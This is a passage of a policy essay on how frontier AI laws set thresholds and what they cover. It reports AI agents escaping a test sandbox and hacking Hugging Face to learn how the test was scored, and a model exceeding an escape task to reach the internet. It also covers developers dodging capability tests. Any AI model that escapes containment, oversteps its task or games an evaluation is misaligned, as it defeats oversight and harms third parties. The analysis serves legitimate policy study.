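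Companies also change the policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. By August 2026, as models approached the critical thresholds, the company was rewriting its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

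Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. The company had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to a summary on a technology site, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

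The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July. Not every change weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

Supporters of the February revision argued that it makes little sense for one company to stop while its rivals carry on. They may well be right, but that means a voluntary threshold is least likely to hold when competition is intense. A statute could bind every developer at once, and none of them could rewrite it as their next model approached the threshold. But it is hard to decide what the statute should say. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts don't agree on what that is.

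### A classified threshold

The US executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decide what makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber abilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

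In practice, companies may feel less free to refuse. Industry executives say bypassing the review is risky in case safety concerns come up later, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The government has also acted more forcefully outside the order. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

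The White House finished the framework by the August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified and the rest is unpublished. Secrecy makes it much harder to design a model to fit the rule. Nvidia could give the H20 a performance of 2,368 because it knew the limit was 2,400, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't stop just below it, and one that hasn't seen the test tasks can't train on them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the tests give the government early warning of new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

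The burden falls mainly on developers outside the discussions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out. A smaller company can't tell whether its next model will qualify or how much time to allow for a review. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and the government make the final decision. The public may never learn of a review, because neither side has to publish the results or say that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

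The companies that use the process most may be able to work out the secret threshold, because a developer that asked about successive versions of a model would learn something from each answer. If each yes or no halved the range in which the threshold could be, five answers would narrow it to about 3% of its original width. A better compromise would be to publish the abilities tested and the pass mark but keep the tasks secret, as examination boards do. ARC Prize does roughly this, with public games for practice and a separate set for official scores.

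The framework also gives up much of the advantage of a capability trigger. According to Ramkumar, it covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities and exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too. The framework can therefore treat two models with the same hacking ability differently because of how their developers release them, and it exempts the kind that nobody can recall once it is released. The government made the exemption partly to support American open-source AI, and probably few Chinese developers would have joined a voluntary American review anyway.

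The boundary is unclear even among closed models. Ramkumar's sources said that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, and that the term might not cover Meta and SpaceX.

### Designation in Europe

The EU uses capability to add models to those its compute threshold already covers. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the threshold, is the obvious candidate.

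Designation avoids two of the problems with a fixed pass mark. The Commission can weigh several kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single score, and the developer knows exactly when its new duties begin because they follow from a formal decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. However, designation will usually come after release, because someone first has to notice the model, test it and persuade the Commission to act. If the weights are already public by then, the Commission can impose duties on the developer but can't retrieve the copies.

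### How developers could move around a test

If legal duties begin when a test result crosses a threshold, a developer can avoid them by testing less or by testing with a weak harness. The motive would usually be to avoid finding out that the model is above the threshold, and would rarely be to save money. The most expensive Astra run in ARC Prize's results cost about $50,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training, although realistic tests of hacking or biology can cost far more. A law can remove this incentive by requiring tests regardless of what the developer expects them to find, and by treating untested models as above the threshold.

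A developer could also **restrict the public version** and use a stronger one itself. A test of the public version alone would not show what the company can do with the unrestricted model. A model that refuses dangerous requests can also look incapable of them. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. Limiting a release can be good for safety, as when Anthropic strictly limited access to its Mythos model after finding that it was good at discovering flaws in software. The American review has a related gap, because its 30 days end at a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that stays inside the company may never be reviewed.

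Finally, a developer may **discover only after training that it is covered**. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to avoid the law, and it leaves out risks that arise before the final test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's recent concerns about internal development to Astra and to the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased model. Testing at intervals during training would help, but the law would need another trigger to determine which training runs require it.

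### Compute first, tests later

Compute can serve as that trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the kind of two-stage rule Heim and Koessler favour, a planned training run above a compute threshold would bring only light duties, and heavier duties would depend on test results.

The order of the stages matters. Suppose a compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, while a lower threshold catches 98% and 60%. Suppose also that tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that the errors of the two methods are independent. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of the trade-off:

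| Rule for the heavier duties | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 80% | 20% |
| Above the compute threshold and flagged by tests | 72% | 2% |
| Above the lower compute threshold and flagged by tests | 88% | 6% |
| Above the compute threshold or flagged by tests | 98% | 28% |

Adding capability tests to an existing compute threshold spares most harmless models but also misses more of the dangerous ones, because a model is regulated only if it meets both conditions. Lowering the compute threshold makes up for this, and is easier to justify when crossing it leads only to a test. Regulating models that meet either condition would catch the most dangerous models, but the regulator would have to test every model, however small. A power of designation like the EU's works similarly but requires less testing, since the regulator tests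 a small model only when it has some reason for suspicion.

The rule would also have to specify how to test. The METR and ARC Prize results suggest using the strongest harness available, deciding in advance how to score cheating, and covering a model when the upper end of its confidence interval exceeds the threshold. This would cover some harmless models, so developers should be able to get them exempted by providing better evidence. Regulators would need to replace the tests often because scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 62.7% for Astra in September. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. Being able to replace the metric matters even more for tests than for compute.

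Capability tests also need staff to run them. For a regulator with an evaluation unit as small as the Commission's, a low compute threshold would work only if developers or independent laboratories did most of the testing and the regulator checked a sample.

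## What frontier AI laws have covered, missed and moved

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test came that July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state.

### The attack on Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine on OpenAI's research network until they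 reached one with internet access. They then got into Hugging Face's systems, partly by using stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It also said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the test answers. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

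### Why OpenAI owed no report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. To be catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
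3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour are excluded.

Nobody was hurt in the attack, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so the first three definitions don't apply. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold, which is based on harm rather than compute.

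The law's fourth definition requires no injury, and it excludes only tests meant to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. KQED therefore goes slightly too far when it describes the law as limited to death, injury and catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack, but would have to show that the agents deceived the company as well as breaking through its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

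Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered a different explanation in December 2026. He said the state's own review identified the law's reliance on the 10^26-operation threshold as the cause. This is possible because the statute requires a developer to report only incidents that involve its frontier models, and encourages reports for other foundation models. If every model in the attack had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would not have had to report it, however much damage the models did. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the case because OpenAI doesn't publish training totals.

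But compute can't be the whole explanation. A model far above the line would still have had to meet one of the four definitions.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute line to 10^25 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| Make any loss of control reportable | Only if at least one of the models had used more than 10^26 operations |
| Both changes | Yes, if at least one of the models had used more than 10^25 operations |

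The harm tests alone were enough to exempt OpenAI, and the compute threshold may have exempted it too. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53's purpose as generating information about AI risks to improve later policy, yet the most informative incident of the year fell outside the law's reporting rule.

The company can still be liable under other laws. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

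### What OpenAI and the state would change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

This would close a gap in the definitions. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations has used only 7.5 × 10^25, so an incident at that point arguably involves no frontier model.

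OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, which fits the Hugging Face attack well. But KQED describes another unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Posting to a public site doesn't require breaking into it, so OpenAI's definition probably wouldn't cover that escape, even though the containment failure was similar.

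The state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further. It would make any loss of control reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. These proposals fit the harm explanation better than McCandlish's explanation, since they change what counts as an incident and would not by themselves affect models below the compute threshold.

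The review would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger.

It is less clear who would have these duties. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin and UA.News describe standards for large or major ones. If the Legislature attached the new duties to SB 53's current definitions, a shutdown power meant for emergencies might not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

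Another proposal is for the state to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This would require a new definition of AI research, and Wiblin warns that companies might relabel such work to stay under the limit. For instance, an agent that writes faster training software could be doing AI research or ordinary engineering, and the same chips could run both.

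Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have stuck with his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have treated some autonomous behaviour by a covered model as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. The attack might well have qualified, but only if a covered model was involved, and SB 1047 used the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53 and added a cost test.

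### Claude models below the line

McCandlish also said in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counted the operations. No outsider has verified the claim.

If it is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic but not most of its new models. "Most" implies that at least one model was above the threshold, and training one frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic must publish a safety framework. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the law requires release and incident reports only for those. California does not require the safety assessments that Anthropic publishes for its other models. If all its models had stayed below 10^26, Anthropic would have had no duties under SB 53, even though it is one of the world's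 leading developers.

This looks like technical drift. Better training methods let developers get more from each operation, and OpenAI had apparently made a similar move with GPT-5 before any American threshold was in force. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters a lot to a company with millions of customers. Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the law, since it supported SB 53 in 2025 and already published the kind of documents the law requires. It also announced that it was below the threshold and asked the government to lower it, which a company trying to evade the law would be unlikely to do.

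However, the evidence doesn't rule out redesign. Several totals near 9.5 × 10^25 would suggest it more strongly than totals near 3 × 10^25. The totals also depend on the counting method, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to treat synthetic data, and including or excluding it can move a model across the threshold. Anthropic's internal budgets from before each run would be the best evidence of what it intended.

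Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a lower threshold, because it already pays for careful testing and disclosure and its competitors would then have to bear some of the same costs. The statement may still be true, but this interest is a reason to want the figures. California has no obvious source for them other than the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 puts duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put them on compute providers, which might have had records to compare with the company's figures.

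In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Earlier versions of the bill could have addressed some of these risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments made in response to opponents excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, which could have been used to move the compute threshold. When Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the final law in October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, so the threshold was already narrow when California adopted it.

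The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page now invites comments on the three main definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). Only the Legislature can change them. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

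The delay affects where the threshold should be set. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, capabilities that took 10^26 operations when California adopted SB 53 would take slightly fewer than 10^25 by January 2028, already putting them below a new threshold of 10^25.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. The main reason, which follows from McCandlish's disclosure, is that a rule for frontier models should cover the models that the leading laboratories sell. This threshold would also match the European one.

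David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the lower threshold would cover smaller firms. The cost of compute gives his objection some support. H100 chips running at 40% of full speed take about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which many start-ups can raise.

Whether the objection holds depends on how the law uses the new threshold. SB 53's basic duties have no revenue test, so changing 10^26 to 10^25 throughout the statute would bring in small firms, as Sacks fears. A separate 10^25 threshold that applied only above $500 million in revenue would leave them out.

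A spending test is another way to exempt small firms. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, with no compute threshold. The bill would cover a company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The table compares the options for four invented companies, none of which has trained a model above 10^26.

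| Company | SB 53 today | 10^25 for everyone | 10^25 only above $500 million revenue | Michigan spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: $20 billion revenue, 6 × 10^25 operations, $10 billion AI spending | No duties | All duties | All duties | Covered |
| Small start-up: $40 million revenue, 2 × 10^25 operations, $60 million AI spending | No duties | Basic duties | No duties | Not covered |
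| Rich start-up: no revenue, 8 × 10^25 operations, $1 billion AI spending | No duties | Basic duties | No duties | Covered |
| Retail chain: $50 billion revenue, 10^23 operations, $3 million on its largest model | No duties | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

The revenue test addresses Sacks's objection, but it also exempts start-ups that have plenty of funding and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product to sell. A spending test covers such a company before it earns anything. But spending is harder to audit than total revenue, because the company has to decide which salaries and cloud bills count as AI development. An investor might also provide computing at a discount, in which case the company's spending would understate the chips it used.

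A combination would work better than either test alone. The law could apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has either high revenue or high AI spending. This would exclude small start-ups but still cover rich ones. Sacks could still object that a legislature might later lower the dollar amounts, but a legislature could lower any threshold.

### Regulating the company

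Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the company itself, with a trigger such as its total yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they worry about come from how a laboratory operates, including how well it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models. These risks don't closely follow the number of computing operations used to build any one model. *Trust but Verify* discloses that Ball has since joined OpenAI, but the proposal predates the move.

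The Hugging Face attack illustrates the case for regulating companies rather than individual models. At least two models took part, one of them unreleased, in a test run by one company, OpenAI. A duty that applied to the whole company would require it to report the escape without anyone having to work out which model did what or how many operations each had used. The duty would also still apply as training became more efficient, because efficiency gains don't make a company smaller.

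A law with a company-based trigger has to define which entities count as part of the company. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, where an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A technology group therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no income. The rule matters for xAI, which combined with the social network X in 2025, because X's advertising revenue alone is well over the $500 million threshold.

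The statute doesn't define control as a percentage of shares. A parent company clearly controls a wholly owned subsidiary, but it is harder to say who controls a laboratory with two equal owners. A large company that buys a minority stake in a start-up and supplies most of its chips may not control it, in which case the large company's revenue wouldn't be counted with the start-up's. The start-up could then have a large company's resources and still be treated as a small firm. Counting AI spending would reduce this problem, as long as the law valued donated or discounted computing at its market price.

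As Bommasani and colleagues object, a rule based only on company size still misses a small company with a very capable model, and distilling such a model from a stronger one takes few resources. Regulating the company therefore works best for risks that large laboratories create, such as secret internal use of models, and less well for a dangerous model that anyone with $10 million could build.

Two American proposals have moved towards this approach. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require licences only above very large revenue and AI-spending thresholds, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also permanently prevent states from enforcing their own frontier rules. In California, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed measure that would have created a state AI Safety Commission. The measure defined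 a "frontier AI company" partly by scale and by whether the company did substantial AI research and development in California.

The second condition is a mistake if the law is meant to be hard to escape. A company could move its researchers to Nevada and no longer be covered, even if it kept selling to Californians. SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't include the developer's location.

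### What the laws attach to

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, even for free and wherever the provider trained it. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Training a model in Germany doesn't by itself trigger the duties if the model never reaches the EU market.

A developer can avoid the duties by refusing to supply the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then have to document a model it didn't train, and possibly assess it for systemic risk. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for the model in the EU, but a small European company could find the duties almost impossible to meet.

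The American state laws apply to developers. New York's law requires a connection between the model and the state, but the definitions in California's SB 53 don't. In practice, California needs jurisdiction over a company to fine it, and Wiblin notes that the state's rules can apply, within limits, to companies that do business in California but aren't based there.

Those limits would probably be tested in court. Wiblin expects companies to argue that stronger rules violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, and that emergency shutdowns deny them due process. A 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens the second argument. It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But that law applied to meat sold in California, so a duty to report on a model used only inside a laboratory in another state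 would be harder to defend.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have kept AI products out of the EU, or delivered them late, several times.

| Product | What happened | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in the EU in March 2025 | Privacy, over training on users' posts |
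| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them, and later licences excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; privacy was the main dispute |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Reached US users in October 2024 and EU users about five months later | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Released in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |

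These cases show that companies will withhold products, and that most of the delays lasted months. They provide little evidence about compute thresholds. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after every release in the table. Privacy and competition law have no compute threshold, so Google and Meta could not have avoided their disputes by training smaller models. Companies might have withheld some products in anticipation of the AI Act, but in most of these cases they cited another law or a regulator had already intervened.

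The cause is unusually clear in Apple's case. Apple kept AI features off iPhones in the EU and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on a few large platforms, including the iPhone's operating system. Those duties don't apply to the Mac's operating system, and Apple offered the same features on Macs in the EU. A general fear of European AI regulation would have affected both products.

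Withholding a product is different from moving its development. When Meta kept its image models from European companies, it had not moved their training, and the models could still affect Europe. Someone elsewhere could use a withheld model to attack a hospital's computers in Lyon, and the developer would owe the Commission no safety report. A rule based on market access therefore protects Europe from cross-border risks only if the developer wants the European market enough to comply.

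No developer is publicly known to have withheld a model from Europe because of the 10^25 threshold. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because companies seldom explain which legal duty delayed a release, and translation, a shortage of chips or a staged launch can also cause delays.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it later opened several European offices. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The governor vetoed the bill, so this warning was never tested. When California passed SB 53 the next year, OpenAI stayed, and 11 months later it asked for a stricter law. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, so this is only modest evidence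 that the earlier warning was exaggerated.

Surveys, like threats, are weak evidence that companies will move. The German organisation appliedAI asked 113 European AI start-ups about the proposed AI Act in late 2022, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. Considering a move didn't commit them to anything, and they were trying to influence a law that the EU had not finished writing. A better study would follow the same firms and count how many left.

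In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri disputes the broader claim that countries must weaken AI safety rules or lose the industry. Abiri argues that investment often flows towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that any lead a country gains from deregulation is short-lived, because AI capabilities spread within months. The second argument is stronger, because investment in a regulated place doesn't show that the regulation attracted it. California had most of the leading American laboratories long before SB 53, so investment there shows only that the rules have not yet outweighed the state's other attractions.

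Most frontier training was already happening outside California. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft data centres in Iowa. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024, in an empty factory where it could get power quickly. California was considering SB 1047 at the time, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported the bill, so evasion is an unlikely motive. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York, after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. The choice of New York suggests that Anthropic was not trying to avoid the law, though the location made little legal difference because the law is based on deployment.

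Electricity prices and grid access explain these choices better than regulation does. A 100-day training run on a cluster that draws 100 megawatts uses 240 million kilowatt-hours, so a price difference of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour changes its cost by $24 million. Industrial electricity costs over 10 cents per kilowatt-hour more in California than in Texas. Training in Texas would therefore save more than twice the $10 million compliance cost used in the earlier examples, and the developer would also save money every day the cluster served customers. Being able to connect to the grid a year earlier may be worth even more.

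Europe is similar. In a 2025 Epoch AI survey, about three-quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15% was in China, leaving little for Europe. Energy prices, capital and the location of the big cloud companies had produced most of that gap before the AI Act's duties began, so it would be wrong to count it as leakage. Mistral, France's leading developer, called for a delay to the Act in 2025 but chose a site south of Paris for its own data centre.

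A developer can rent computing in another state without moving anyone, but moving its researchers is harder because they have homes, families and other possible employers nearby. Wiblin, who is campaigning for an urgent new rule, argues that the leading companies couldn't escape it by leaving California because they could not get all their researchers out within months. That argument is sound over that period, but over five or ten years a company could do its hiring elsewhere.

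Some AI businesses have moved because of government rules. Chinese developers rented chips in Malaysia when export controls kept the same chips out of China. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after US officials questioned an American firm's investment in it. Manus builds agents on other companies' models, so no training threshold would have applied to it. In both cases the rules cut companies off from something they needed, and moving restored access. A requirement to write a safety report doesn't cut a laboratory off from chips or money, so it gives the laboratory much less reason to move.

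No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run, its headquarters or its researchers because of SB 53 or the AI Act's compute threshold. This is weak evidence that none will. When McCandlish made his disclosure, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, its duties were light, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. If most of Anthropic's models were already below the threshold, the company had even less reason to move. California's proposed shutdown power and limits on AI research would burden developers far more, so they would be a better test of whether developers will move.

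### Models kept inside the company

A developer can also avoid most release duties without moving anything, by using a model only internally. A safety regulator should probably worry about this more than about companies moving data centres across state lines, because the company still has the capability but no longer publishes reports on it.

Events in 2026 show that an internal model can harm outsiders. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers and needed no release report. KQED also reports that in an April test, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the task and built a way to reach the wider internet.

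None of this shows that the companies kept models internal to avoid a law. Companies always have models they haven't finished testing, and a delay can be the responsible choice when a model is good at hacking. The motive would be clear only if a company finished a model, judged it safe enough to sell, and held it back to avoid a report. That seems unlikely under SB 53, because a release report costs very little compared with the revenue from a leading model. It would be more plausible if a law required outside audits for released models but not for those used internally.

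Outsiders can't measure how common internal use is, because the state keeps developers' summaries of the risks from internal use confidential. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Under the current definitions, an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not appear in it.
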